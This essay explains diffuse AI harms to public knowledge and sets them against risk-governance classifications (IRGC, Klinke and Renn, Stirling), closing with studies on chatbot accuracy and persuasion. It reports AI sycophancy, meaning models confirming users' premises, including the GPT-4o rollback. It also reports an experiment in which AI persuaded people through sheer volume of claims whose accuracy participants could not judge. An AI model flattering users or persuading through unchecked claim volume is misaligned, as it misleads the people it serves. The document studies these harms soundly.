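# Governing AI's diffuse harms to public knowledge when the risk cannot be quantified

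## What are diffuse epistemic harms from AI?

Diffuse epistemic harms from artificial intelligence are gradual losses in what people know, whom they trust and how well they reason together. "Epistemic" means "concerning knowledge". The harms build up from very many AI outputs, each of which may be acceptable on its own. Scholars began to discuss them as chatbots became a common way to look things up, draft documents and form opinions. In *AI and Epistemic Risk* (2024), an interview by Hendrix, the media scholar John Wihbey contrasted killer robots with "middle tier problems", which Wihbey expected to emerge as AI came to mediate the whole information environment. Governments and companies usually manage a dangerous technology by estimating how often it will fail and how much harm each failure will do. These problems are hard to govern that way because nobody can identify a particular failure.

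Suppose forty city governments each ask the same chatbot to draft a public paper on traffic congestion. Every draft is accurate and politically moderate, and a careful official approves it. All forty papers describe congestion as a problem of peak-hour demand and offer residents the same short list of road charges, extra buses and staggered working hours. If the officials had written the papers themselves, some would have been worse, but a few might have asked why so many jobs are so far from housing. Residents read nothing false in the papers, but they never see that question, which might have changed the debate.

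*AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a March 2026 working draft by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, argues that when many people rely on a few similarly trained models, the public may hear a problem described in fewer ways. It argues that this harms democracy even where the default description is moderate, though it grants that some standardisation is useful because people need to understand one another.

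### Harm, risk and quantitative risk assessment

Epistemic harm is damage to people's ability to form true beliefs, judge evidence or reason together, and it can occur without AI. Fleisher and Šešelja (2022), in *Responsibility for Collective Epistemic Harms*, count an event as an epistemic harm when it makes people worse off in knowledge or inquiry. Their example is peptic ulcers, which doctors in the early twentieth century attributed to either excess stomach acid or bacteria. The bacteria were hard to find and acid blockers eased the symptoms, so researchers dropped the bacterial explanation, although the evidence had never refuted it. In the 1980s Marshall and Warren discovered *Helicobacter pylori*, the bacterium that turned out to be the main cause. No single scientist could have prevented the delay, and nobody had organised a group that could.

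Yang, Casper and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to whole societies in *AI Epistemic Risks*. In their account, AI may damage humanity's collective capacity to form accurate beliefs, reason well and keep its information environment healthy.

A diffuse harm consists of many small effects spread over many people and a long time, with no single event or culprit. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes a similar category, accumulative systemic risks. These arise from the way many people and organisations adopt AI, so they do not require any one system to behave badly, and responsibility is spread across many actors. Mass unemployment, which the paper lists alongside the erosion of knowledge, is a diffuse harm but not an epistemic one. When one forged document misleads one judge, the harm is epistemic but not diffuse.

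Risk is the possibility of harm, as distinct from the harm itself. Quantitative risk assessment estimates a risk as the probability of defined damage combined with its severity. Take a factory press. Suppose that 200 presses of the same model have each run for 2,000 hours, and that 40 of them broke down, once each. That makes 40 failures in 400,000 hours, or one per 10,000 hours. A press that runs 2,000 hours a year will therefore fail 0.2 times a year on average. If each failure costs €50,000 in repairs and lost output, the expected damage is

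0.2 failures per year × €50,000 per failure = €10,000 per year.

A manager can act on the figure. A device that halves the failure rate and costs €3,000 a year would save €5,000 a year, so it is worth buying. Specialists in risk governance classify risks as simple, complex, uncertain or ambiguous, and they would call this one simple. The calculation works because everyone agrees on what a breakdown is, past breakdowns supply a rate, and each breakdown has a price. The calculation fails at the first step for the forty traffic papers, because a paper that leaves out an unusual question has not broken down.

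### How the harms arise

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe government as a loop. Citizens send in votes, comments and complaints, institutions turn these into decisions, and the institutions then explain the decisions in a form that citizens can contest. They identify seven ways AI could weaken the loop: belief homogenization, belief reinforcement, congested bureaucracy, epistemic flood, unauditable authority, normative centralization and power concentration. They believe all seven are already visible to some degree. But they argue mainly from mechanisms and examples, which explain how the damage could happen better than they show how much has happened.

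Belief homogenization, in which people's beliefs become more alike, begins in training. Developers tune a model on people's ratings of its answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, and answers that raters find unhelpful or unsafe become rarer. The remaining answers tend to be uncontroversial. When people use the model to summarise an issue or collect arguments, its usual framing passes into their own writing. This is harder to challenge than a newspaper's slant because chatbot conversations are private, so rivals have nothing public to object to. According to *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), people may let AI form their beliefs as well as draft their text, and the effects can spread through social networks even if most users form their own beliefs.

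Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues accept the argument that competition will solve the problem in research, because companies want models that can make scientific discoveries, and discovery needs unusual ideas. They doubt that this holds for government communications, legal and compliance work or routine conversation, where users often prefer consistent wording that exposes nobody to blame. The traffic papers are also among these uses.

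AI models tend to confirm a user's premise when they ought to challenge it, which hardens the views that people already have. Researchers call this sycophancy. Contested questions often have no agreed answer to train on, so training rewards answers that seem helpful, and agreeing with the user seems helpful. An assistant with long-term memory can fit its answers more closely to the user after each conversation. OpenAI rolled back an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 because of such behaviour, but Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues consider the repair partial because the training incentives remain. They say sycophancy becomes a public harm only if assistants displace sources that used to expose people to disagreement, memory and personalisation become common, and providers gain more from keeping users than from correcting them. An assistant that knows a user well could equally present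 an opponent's case in terms that the user finds persuasive, but whether companies will build such assistants depends largely on what they earn from them.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues hold that convergence and hardening can occur together, because people's wording and framing may grow alike while their convictions move apart. This is coherent, but it makes the theory easy to confirm. Researchers who find opinions converging and researchers who find them diverging could both claim support for it, unless they said beforehand whether they were studying framing or conviction.

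Plausible content now takes less effort to make than to check, and this imbalance drives the "epistemic flood". *Quo Vadis?* (2026), a study of AI in science, contains a small example. Someone posted preprints (papers that no journal has yet reviewed) about an apparently invented disease, "Bixonimania", under the name of a researcher who does not exist. Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and ChatGPT all repeated the claim, and so did human researchers who relied on AI output. Undoing such a claim means finding its variants, tracing where they came from, writing a correction and getting it to the people who saw the original. True but unsourced material adds to the flood because it takes time to check too. The same imbalance causes congested bureaucracy, in which AI-written submissions arrive faster than staff can read them.

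The same abundance also reduces trust in true material. Once people know that anyone can fabricate a convincing recording, they have some reason to doubt the real ones. *The Generative AI Paradox* (Ferrara, 2026) distinguishes credulity, or believing convincing fakes, from cynicism, or believing nothing, including sound evidence. Cynicism helps anyone incriminated by a genuine recording, because they can delay the consequences by calling it fake. It is also hard to correct, since each doubter may be behaving reasonably. Ferrara calls the added burden of establishing what happened an "epistemic tax" on everyone.

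People's skills can weaken when they rely on AI. A search engine returns a list of documents for the user to compare, while a chatbot returns a finished answer. In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) see the danger in evaluation becoming optional. On their account, skills can keep weakening even when the answers are right. Elise Silva, an information scholar, told Hendrix that she worried in particular about the ability to compare sources, which students take years to acquire. She also admitted that earlier generations had similar fears about new technology and that "we're okay still". *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) raises the deeper objection that choosing which skills to protect is a value judgement, and that people may gain new skills in working with machines while they lose old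 ones. Counting only the losses would therefore exaggerate the damage.

The last kind of harm is control of knowledge by a few firms. Developers write the document, often called a constitution or model specification, that sets which topics a model will discuss and which views it treats as legitimate. A government that buys the model also gets those choices. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues call this normative centralization and compare it with dependence on the SWIFT payment network. A state that loses access to SWIFT knows it is being coerced, whereas a model's defaults may influence an administration without anyone noticing. Buyers can often change the defaults, and a country with enough computing power can adapt an openly released model, so the danger is greatest for institutions that lack the skill or the mandate to do either. Those that do adapt a model must still decide whose values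 it should reflect.

Two of the seven failure modes extend beyond knowledge. Unauditable authority arises when officials rely on systems whose reasons nobody can reliably reconstruct, so citizens cannot contest the resulting decisions. Power concentration, the broadest failure mode, arises when institutions replace people's labour and cooperation with AI and therefore have less reason to listen to them.

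Alignment, the work of making AI models act as people intend, would remove only part of these harms. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that flooding, congestion and the concentration of power would persist however well alignment succeeded, because they stem from cost and scale. They see homogenization, flattery and the export of a developer's values as partly products of current alignment methods. They expect technical progress, such as more faithful explanations from models, to help directly only with unauditable authority, and even there it would not address the volume of decisions or trade secrecy.

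### A second classification

*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues at Google, 2026) sorts the harms by whether they fall on a person or on society. The two lists overlap heavily, as the table shows, but differ in emphasis.

| Kind of harm | Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | Marchal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Convergence of beliefs | Belief homogenization | Epistemic homogenization |
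| Flattery that hardens views | Belief reinforcement | Epistemic silos and reduced discovery |
| Content cheaper to make than to check | Epistemic flood; congested bureaucracy | Epistemic distortion and manipulation |
| Loss of trust in true material | Part of epistemic flood | Part of epistemic distortion |
| Weakening of skills | Touched on under belief homogenization | Cognitive deskilling; collective cognitive atrophy |
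| Control of knowledge by few firms | Normative centralization; power concentration | Touched on under epistemic homogenization |

The Google list has two headings for skill loss, which is natural because it starts from the individual user, while the seven-part list has no separate heading for it. Power dominates the end of the seven-part list, but Marchal and colleagues mention it only in passing. They also describe a mechanism that involves no human reader. For example, an AI agent compiling a market report picks up a fictional story about a company's collapse and reports it as news. Other AI systems then spread the report, so it seems to have several independent sources.

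Marchal and colleagues describe benefits as well as risks. AI agents could flag errors in political debate, help a patient question a doctor's advice, or argue the minority view in a committee that agrees too easily. Several of these benefits are the opposite of harms in the table. Whether the overall effect is good or bad therefore depends on how companies design the systems and how people use them, and cannot be determined from a list of mechanisms.

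### Discrete harms

In early 2024 an employee in Hong Kong joined a video meeting with what appeared to be senior colleagues and then authorised large transfers to several accounts. Ferrara recounts that fraudsters had fabricated the meeting from public video and voice recordings. This harm is discrete because it has a date, a victim, a sum of money and perpetrators whom the police can look for. A chatbot's answer that falsely accuses a named person of a crime is also discrete, because the person can quote it and demand a correction. A resident of one of the forty cities has no such false statement to quote. The official used an ordinary tool with care, and the company supplied a balanced draft.

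A harm can affect many people without being diffuse. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) reports that, at the peak of one incident, users of the chatbot Grok generated about 6,700 sexualised or otherwise non-consensual images an hour. One such image might score 2 or 3 for severity and the whole pattern 4 or 5, but each image still wrongs a particular person. The paper also includes a case closer to a diffuse harm. OpenAI reported in 2025 that roughly 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed risk signs for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Few of those conversations would count as an incident by themselves, and the figure does not establish that the conversations caused the distress.

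Discrete harms can contribute to diffuse ones. In January 2024, robocalls with a synthetic imitation of President Biden's voice reached an estimated 25,000 New Hampshire voters and urged them not to vote in the primary. Investigators could trace the calls, but not any wariness they caused towards later, genuine campaign messages, because it would be spread over thousands of people and mixed with their other reasons to distrust phone calls.

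The difference affects what an analyst can record. *AI Harmonics* (2025) defines AI harm broadly enough to include intangible damage to society, but its assessment method needs a dataset of incidents, each with an AI system and a severity. The Hong Kong fraud fits such a dataset easily. For the traffic papers, an analyst could name the system but not the incident or its severity.

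## How does risk governance sort risks, and what does it prescribe for each kind?

Risk governance is a field of research and advice on how societies make decisions about risks when knowledge and power are spread among many parties. Van Asselt and Renn stress in *Risk governance* that not every risk is simple enough to calculate from probability and effect. The reason the calculation fails points to a remedy. If the causes are complicated, experts can untangle them. If data are missing, it may be wise to limit exposure until they arrive. If people disagree about what would count as damage, they have to talk about it, because better data will not end the disagreement.

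### From Greek myths to four kinds of risk

The scheme began in 1998, when the German Advisory Council on Global Change, which advises the German government on environmental policy, looked for a way to compare hazards as different as dams, earthquakes and global warming. Ortwin Renn, a sociologist on the council, and the researcher Andreas Klinke did most of the work on the classification. *Prometheus Unbound* (Klinke and Renn, 1999) sets out eight criteria. To the familiar pair, extent of damage and probability, it adds incertitude (the doubt that remains after probability is estimated), geographical spread, persistence, irreversibility, the delay between cause and damage, and the potential to mobilise people whose interests or values the risk violates. A broken factory press scores low on everything except damage and probability, so an analyst can multiply those two and ignore the rest.

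Klinke and Renn then grouped risks by their extreme scores into six classes with names from Greek myth. Sword of Damocles risks, such as nuclear power stations, are very unlikely to cause a disaster, but the disaster would be enormous. With Cyclops risks, such as earthquakes, experts know roughly how bad the damage could be but not how likely it is. With Pythia risks, such as the collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet, they know neither. Cassandra risks, such as climate change, are probable and grave but so slow that people ignore the warnings. Medusa risks, such as electromagnetic fields, frighten the public far more than they frighten experts. Pandora's box risks are changes that spread widely, last long and become hard to reverse before anyone can tie them to particular damage.

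Diffuse epistemic harm is closest to the Pandora's box class of risk. Klinke and Renn (2006), in *Systemic Risks as Challenge for Policy Making in Risk Governance*, note that people often discover such damage only after its cause has spread everywhere. But their classification left out a neighbouring group, small accidents that claim many victims because they are so frequent, such as car crashes. The original scheme therefore covered cumulative small harms only if they were also persistent and hard to reverse. It covered loss of trust only as a side effect. Researchers in Stuttgart later divided the mobilisation criterion into four parts, one of which covered how a risk can spill over into financial markets or damage the credibility of institutions.

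The six classes led to three styles of management: science-based for Damocles and Cyclops, precautionary for Pythia and Pandora, and discussion-based for Cassandra and Medusa. By 2002, in *Risk Analysis*, Klinke and Renn were describing risks directly by what makes them hard to handle, which is their complexity, uncertainty and ambiguity. Renn used these terms in the framework of the International Risk Governance Council, a Swiss foundation that began work in Geneva in 2003. Morgan, Florin and colleagues (2025), in *The International Risk Governance Council*, an account by former insiders, recall that its founders thought many risks too tangled for anyone simply to "manage" or "control". Renn wrote the Council's white paper in 2005, and a shorter revision, IRGC (2017), followed. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff, the European Commission and the Health Council of the Netherlands all drew on the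 framework before the Council closed.

### The stages of the framework

The Council separates understanding a risk from deciding what to do about it. It wants different people responsible for each, so that both jobs stay objective and accountable, but wants the two groups to work together on the stages that link them.

In pre-assessment, the first stage, the parties settle what the problem is, who has a stake in it, where its boundaries lie and which laws and warning signs already exist. The Council's example is the American subprime mortgage crisis, which began in 2007. Critics blamed banks and weak regulation, but the Council argues that a broad early look would also have turned up political pressure to widen home ownership and opaque financial products. That is easier to see in hindsight, but the stage still matters because the framing limits what anyone can find later. If the forty cities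 ask only whether their AI-drafted traffic papers are accurate, the answer will be yes and the inquiry will end. They will notice the missing question about housing only if they ask about the range of views that residents hear.

The next step, appraisal, has two halves. Risk assessment covers the hazard, who or what it reaches, how vulnerable they are and, where possible, the probabilities. Concern assessment is a systematic study of what affected groups believe, value and fear about the risk, and what they hope to gain. It uses the methods of psychology and sociology and has the same standing as risk assessment. In the forty cities, it would mean asking residents, councillors and planners whether they mind hearing the same three remedies everywhere, and why. *Conceptualizing social risk in relation to climate change and assisted ecosystem adaptation* extends the requirement to every risk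 that is not routine.

The Council credits this pairing with saving the North Sea herring. The fishery collapsed in 1975 after regulators ignored early warnings, and it had to close. When stocks fell dangerously again in 1995, regulators had better data and understood what a second collapse would mean for fishermen, who took part in the decision to restore quotas. The stock had recovered by 2003 without another closure. But scientists can estimate how many herring there are, so the case supports adding concern assessment to good measurements more than it supports relying on concern assessment without them.

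Next the assessors use the four labels to characterise what they know, and judge whether the risk is acceptable, tolerable or intolerable. An acceptable risk needs no further measures. A tolerable risk is worth running for its benefits, provided it is reduced. An intolerable risk should be avoided. In 2017 the Council gave internet-connected devices as an example of an acceptable risk, because users put up with the danger of hacking in return for convenience. Nuclear power was tolerable in some countries, while others had imposed moratoria or begun to phase it out after the Fukushima accident in 2011. Many countries banned gene editing in human embryos as intolerable, though a British regulator approved one team's research on it in 2016.

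The first of these examples is weak because it treats whatever users tolerate as acceptable. By that test, the chatbots in the forty town halls would also pass because the officials chose to use them, even though the residents who lost a question from the debate had made no such choice. The Council's diagram of the three verdicts poses a second difficulty. It plots probability against severity, so an analyst who has neither figure cannot place a risk on it, even though the Council's text describes the verdict as a matter of values, interests and evidence together.

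Management deals mainly with tolerable risks. Officials compare the options, choose one, carry it out and monitor the result. If the result is disappointing, they reopen the earlier assessment. The Council wants communication and stakeholder involvement at every stage, including the first.

### The four kinds and their strategies

A simple risk has well-known causes and effects, and people broadly agree on how to handle it. The Council's example is car and plane accidents, for which governments have required seat belts and flight recorders. Regulators write a rule or apply an existing one.

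A complex risk has many interacting causes. The Council's example is a large electricity grid, whose failure can spread to hospitals, water and communications. The Council expects expert research to explain most of these interactions, and it prescribes two kinds of measure. Risk-informed measures use the best scientific models to avoid or reduce the danger at its source. Robustness-focused measures strengthen whatever is exposed to the danger, with a margin for what the models miss.

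Uncertainty means that data or understanding are too poor for confident estimates. The Council's example is new organisms released into the environment before their effects have been fully assessed. Precaution limits exposure to the source of the risk and avoids irreversible steps before the evidence is conclusive. Resilience is the exposed system's ability to keep or recover basic functions after a shock. A town with a ferry can be resilient even if its bridge is not robust, because people can still cross when the bridge fails. The Council does not equate precaution with prohibition. In its advice on synthetic biology, the design of organisms not found in nature, it said that regulators should not ban a development merely because it is uncertain.

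Ambiguity arises when people disagree about what a risk means or whether it is acceptable, even when they have the same evidence. The Council's example is genetically modified crops in Europe. Industry promoted the benefits, while much of the public doubted them, feared harm and distrusted the companies' own studies. For ambiguous risks, the Council prescribes a discourse-based strategy, in which everyone with a stake takes part in structured discussion. It hopes this will lead first to tolerance and mutual understanding, and later to reconciliation. *Toward a Commonly Shared Public Policy Perspective for Analyzing Risk Coping Strategies* describes the aim as consensus, which is much more ambitious. An agency that needs consensus may never act, but if it needs only tolerance, it can decide while people still disagree, as long as the losing side thinks the procedure was fair.

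| Kind of risk | Strategy | Who takes part |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | Routine: existing rules and procedures | Regulators and industry experts |
| Complex | Risk-informed and robustness-focused | The above, with outside scientists |
| Uncertain | Precaution-based and resilience-focused | The above, with affected stakeholders |
| Ambiguous | Discourse-based | The above, with civil society |

The last column is what the Council calls its "escalator" of participation. Renn (2016), in *Inclusive Resilience*, connects the upper three steps to capabilities a society needs: adapting to complex risks, coping with uncertain ones and letting people participate in decisions about ambiguous ones.

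The image of an escalator is only partly right in suggesting that risks get steadily harder from simple to ambiguous. Klinke and Renn point out that complexity which science cannot resolve turns into uncertainty, and that both make ambiguity more likely. But they also say that quite a few simple and almost certain risks cause controversy. Their example is pesticide residues in food, which most analysts think pose an extremely low danger to health, yet many people still demand strict rules. An agency that worked through the steps in order would commission more toxicology for such a dispute, which would not help.

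Most risks are mixtures, as the Council says. One of its examples is gene drives, a technique for spreading a chosen gene through a whole wild population, for instance to stop mosquitoes from carrying malaria. Damage could pass from one ecosystem to the next, nobody can yet predict how an ecosystem would react, and people disagree about whether anyone should alter a wild species at all. The Council therefore recommends combining scenarios, rules that officials can revise, and early public discussion. The mixture can also change as knowledge and attitudes change, so any label is provisional.

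### Interpretive and normative ambiguity

Renn's 2005 white paper distinguishes two kinds of ambiguity. Interpretive ambiguity is disagreement about what the evidence means. If an experiment finds that electromagnetic radiation increases brain activity, one scientist may read this as an early sign of injury and another as a harmless bodily response, although both accept the measurement. Normative ambiguity is disagreement about which values and standards should decide whether an effect is harmful or whether people should have to bear it. The white paper's examples include passive smoking, nuclear power and prenatal genetic screening. Two people can agree on what a prenatal test detects and how often it errs, and still disagree about whether a clinic should offer it.

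The two can occur together, as in the case of the forty traffic papers. Suppose researchers establish that the papers resemble one another far more than those of ten years earlier. Some will conclude that officials now think alike. Others will reply that only the prose has converged and that officials' opinions are as varied as ever. This interpretive dispute would narrow if the researchers agreed beforehand on what would count as a change of opinion, for example in how officials vote or what they say in interviews. Now suppose opinions really have converged. A transport minister may welcome this because forty cities can finally plan a railway together, while a campaigner for new housing sees a loss. Interviews would not settle their disagreement, because it is about how much variety a democracy needs.

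### Three AI risks, sorted

Lawyers sometimes file court documents that cite cases a chatbot has invented. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for doing so. This is a simple risk because people know what causes it, a clerk can look up any citation, and nobody disputes that citing fictitious cases is wrong. Courts don't need a public inquiry to deal with it, because they already have rules on a lawyer's duty to check citations.

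The risk that AI will help someone make a pathogen is partly complex and partly uncertain. It is complex because many steps lie between a chatbot's answer and an outbreak, such as getting materials, learning laboratory skills and producing enough of the agent. Specialists can test how much an AI system helps with each step, but they know much less about how many people would try, because attempts are rare and secret. Since an epidemic could be vast and irreversible, the framework calls for precaution, such as withholding dangerous answers, and resilience, such as disease surveillance and the capacity to make vaccines quickly. Almost everyone agrees that an epidemic is a harm, but some ambiguity remains about the downsides of prevention, because biologists doing legitimate work lose help when a company blocks their questions.

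Convergence of opinion is also uncertain, since researchers know little about how far AI changes what people believe, and it is ambiguous in both senses, as the traffic papers illustrate. Because of the ambiguity, the framework would bring residents, officials, publishers and AI companies together for a structured discussion of how much sameness is too much. Because of the uncertainty, it would also recommend measures that are easy to reverse and safeguards in case they turn out to be wrong. A city might have two papers written independently whenever a decision is hard to undo.

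So AI needs three different responses. A regulator that treated it as a single risk would probably regulate the invented citations too heavily or the convergence too lightly.

### Stirling's grid

Andy Stirling, a science policy scholar at the University of Sussex, proposed a different classification in a 2007 article in *EMBO Reports*. It is a grid based on how confident people are about the probabilities and how confident they are about the possible outcomes, including which outcomes matter.

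| | Confident about outcomes | Not confident about outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| **Confident about probabilities** | Risk | Ambiguity |
| **Not confident about probabilities** | Uncertainty | Ignorance |

"Risk" here means only a situation that quantitative assessment can handle, so simple risks and the more tractable complex ones share a cell. Ambiguity may concern an event that is certain or has already happened, because people can still dispute what sort of event it is.

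Ignorance, which concerns outcomes that nobody has thought of, has no counterpart among the Council's four kinds of risk. Stirling's examples include the damage to the ozone layer from chlorofluorocarbons, gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Experts had not at first imagined that damage, let alone estimated its probability. The Council describes such surprises as a failure of pre-assessment and relies on resilience to absorb them. Stirling gives them more weight, and recommends monitoring, reversible choices and a diversity of technologies so that no single surprise does too much damage. Ignorance matters for AI's effects on knowledge because published lists of harms include only those that somebody has already imagined.

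Stirling is also more sceptical that analysts can resolve ambiguity by adding up people's views, and cites the economist Kenneth Arrow's work on collective choice. For example, three groups might rank three losses from AI, worst first. Publishers put trust first, then skills, then variety of opinion. Teachers put skills first, then variety, then trust. Town councillors put variety first, then trust, then skills. Two of the three groups think losing trust is worse than losing skills, two think losing skills is worse than losing variety, and two think losing variety is worse than losing trust, so the majority views don't produce an overall ranking. Any official who announces one has chosen a method of counting that favours some group.

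Stirling therefore wants advisers to publish several defensible answers, each with its assumptions, and leave the choice to people who are politically accountable for it. He calls this "opening up" a decision, rather than "closing down" on a single recommendation. Renn's discourse leans more towards closing down, since it ultimately aims to reconcile the parties. Renn's approach is more practical for a regulator who has to write a rule, but Stirling's better reflects the fact that discussion cannot end some disputes.

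### Disputes over the sorting

Renn has had doubts about the labels too. The Council defines risk as uncertainty about, and severity of, an activity's consequences. By that definition every risk is uncertain, so "uncertain risk" can only mean a risk that is more uncertain than usual, and someone has to decide how much more. Aven and Renn re-examined all four classes and suggested a modified classification in *Some foundational issues related to risk governance and different types of risks* (2020).

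Who sorts the risks is a more political question, because the label determines who takes part. If officials call a risk simple, they will handle it with industry experts, and citizens who think it ambiguous will not be there to object. The foreword to the European Commission's *goverscience seminar on inclusive risk governance* (2009) opens with a quotation to the effect that "defining risk is an expression of power". Renn anticipated this problem in the 2005 white paper, which proposes that a screening board of assessors, risk managers and key stakeholders assign the initial labels, which can be changed later. If the board cannot agree, Renn suggests a compromise based on worst-case analysis, close monitoring and the ability to withdraw the source of the risk. Somebody must still choose the board, but that choice is at least visible, unlike an official's private judgement.

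Critics also doubt that the Council can separate the assessment of facts from decisions about values, and interpretive ambiguity seems to prove them right. A toxicologist who decides that a change in brain activity counts as "adverse" is making a value judgement within the scientific assessment. The framing chosen in pre-assessment shapes the science even earlier. The Council responds that it separates responsibilities so that decision-makers do not also control the evidence, while assessors and decision-makers share the framing and evaluation stages, where facts and values meet. This division of labour is sensible, but the scientific half of an appraisal will still contain unlabelled value judgements.

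The most practical worry about calling a risk ambiguous is that it gives everyone a reason to postpone action. A company that would lose from regulation can delay it just by keeping the argument going. Klinke and Renn have a partial defence, since they restrict ambiguity to *legitimate* interpretations of the same data, which excludes doubt manufactured for profit. But people with an interest in the outcome will dispute which doubts are legitimate. Europe's argument over genetically modified crops lasted for many years, and in 2015 the EU settled for letting each country restrict cultivation on its own territory. The International Risk Governance Council has itself hesitated over a contentious subject. Its board was uneasy about officially endorsing a 2010 report on reflecting sunlight to cool the planet, so the report came out under its authors' names instead.

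The Council lists "paralysis by analysis" among the failures of risk governance, and warns against elaborate consultation on trivial risks. It also argues that leaving people out can take more time than including them. In Germany, companies that planned to test hydraulic fracturing for gas paid too little attention to local communities, which then mobilised against the projects until the companies cancelled them. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out ozone-depleting chemicals, only two years after scientists had found that chlorofluorocarbons were responsible for the damage. The Council attributes this to negotiations that included industry, scientists and politicians. The comparison slightly overstates the value of discussion, because hardly anyone thought a thinner ozone layer might be good.

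For a purely ambiguous risk, the Council's framework sets no deadline for discussion and no rule for what happens in the meantime. Whether people will come to agree is also uncertain, so officials could adopt cautious, reversible limits while discussion continues. The framework permits such limits but does not require them.

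## What has been measured of AI's effects on knowledge and belief?

Precaution and resilience suit poorly understood risks, so a regulator considering them needs to know how much researchers have learned about AI's epistemic effects. The evidence comes from three kinds of study. Output studies grade what AI systems produce. Person-level studies measure how using AI changes participants' beliefs, skills or trust, and in the better ones, participants are randomly assigned to get the AI or not. Population studies measure a whole profession, electorate or society.

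An output study of the forty traffic papers could count how many causes of congestion each paper names. A person-level study would give some residents an AI-drafted paper and others a human one, then ask both groups what the city could do. A population study would check whether, over ten years, councils that use chatbots come to debate fewer options than councils that do not. An effect at one level does not guarantee an effect at the next. Forty identical papers would not affect opinion if nobody read them, and a change in a reader's opinion may last only a few days.

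### Accuracy

Studies of AI output cost the least to run, and most check accuracy. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a European Broadcasting Union project with the BBC, tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked them 30 news questions, graded 2,709 answers and found a significant problem in 45%. Poor sourcing was the most common problem (31% of answers), followed by inaccuracy (20%) and missing context (14%).

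Gemini raised the average, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, against 30% to 37% for the other three assistants. Without it, the overall figure would be about 34%. The test was also harder than ordinary use, because each question asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, and the broadcaster's own journalists graded the answers. The broadcasters also want more control over how AI companies use their work, which gave them an interest in the result. The BBC had run a similar test some months earlier, and the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% to 37% between the BBC's two rounds.

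Errors about voting can do more direct damage. Innovating for the Public Good's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026) describes a test of seven AI products before the US midterm elections, using questions copied word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and the nonprofit judged that 5.9% could mislead a voter, for instance by causing them to miss a deadline. One in three of Claude's voting answers was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's. In Spanish, 32% of voting answers were refusals, errors or blanks, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. Anthropic told NPR that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface.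 The nonprofit replied that the web version gave comparable results, according to McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*.

*Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reported in September that another test before the same elections found nearly a third of voting answers incomplete or outdated. In 2024, testers for Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* rated about half of the answers they collected as inaccurate. Each group wrote its own questions and drew its own line between an incomplete answer and a wrong one, so the lower figure may not reflect improvement.

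An error rate also means little without knowing what people would have read instead. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) is unusual in comparing chatbots with search engines. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, took 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran and wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. Six chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time, and they let the stories go unchallenged less often than search engines did. The AI summaries above search results did worse than the ordinary links. The test was lenient to search engines, since a results page passed if it had one relevant link that did not repeat the falsehood, whether or not a user would have clicked on it. That strengthens the chatbots' result, though thirty questions are too few for fine comparisons,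 and Google objected that such queries are rare. The political scientist Yamil Velez told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that a year earlier he would have sent voters to a search engine instead, but that AI tools were becoming more accurate and few voters would otherwise spend hours in the county clerk's office.

### Persuasion

Persuasion experiments provide the best evidence of AI's effects on individuals. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text for about 14 minutes with a human or an AI that tried to change their mind, and rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political. The table shows how much further each persuader moved opinion than the control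 chat did.

| Persuader | Preparation | Shift (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | Seven days' notice | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | Three hours' practice | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including world champions | Eight hours' paid research | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | Sixteen hours' research, seven hours' practice | 9.7 |
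| AI | A prompt telling it to supply information | About 12.9 |

The coaching let debaters study the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. This narrowed the gap between them and the AI but did not close it. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the AI was limited to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

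The AI's persuasive advantage appears to come from the number of claims it makes. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation when unrestricted and about 12 when restricted. Across humans and machines, the number of claims predicted persuasion well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could hardly tell accurate from inaccurate claims. These results suggest that people update more on how much they hear than on whether it is true, which makes the experiment relevant to epistemic harm as well as to campaigning.

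At a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised donations by 21 pence per person over the control group, against 7 pence for professional fundraisers, but neither effect was detectable when people made a new donation decision about four and a half months later. The participants were volunteers on a survey site who had agreed to hold such conversations.

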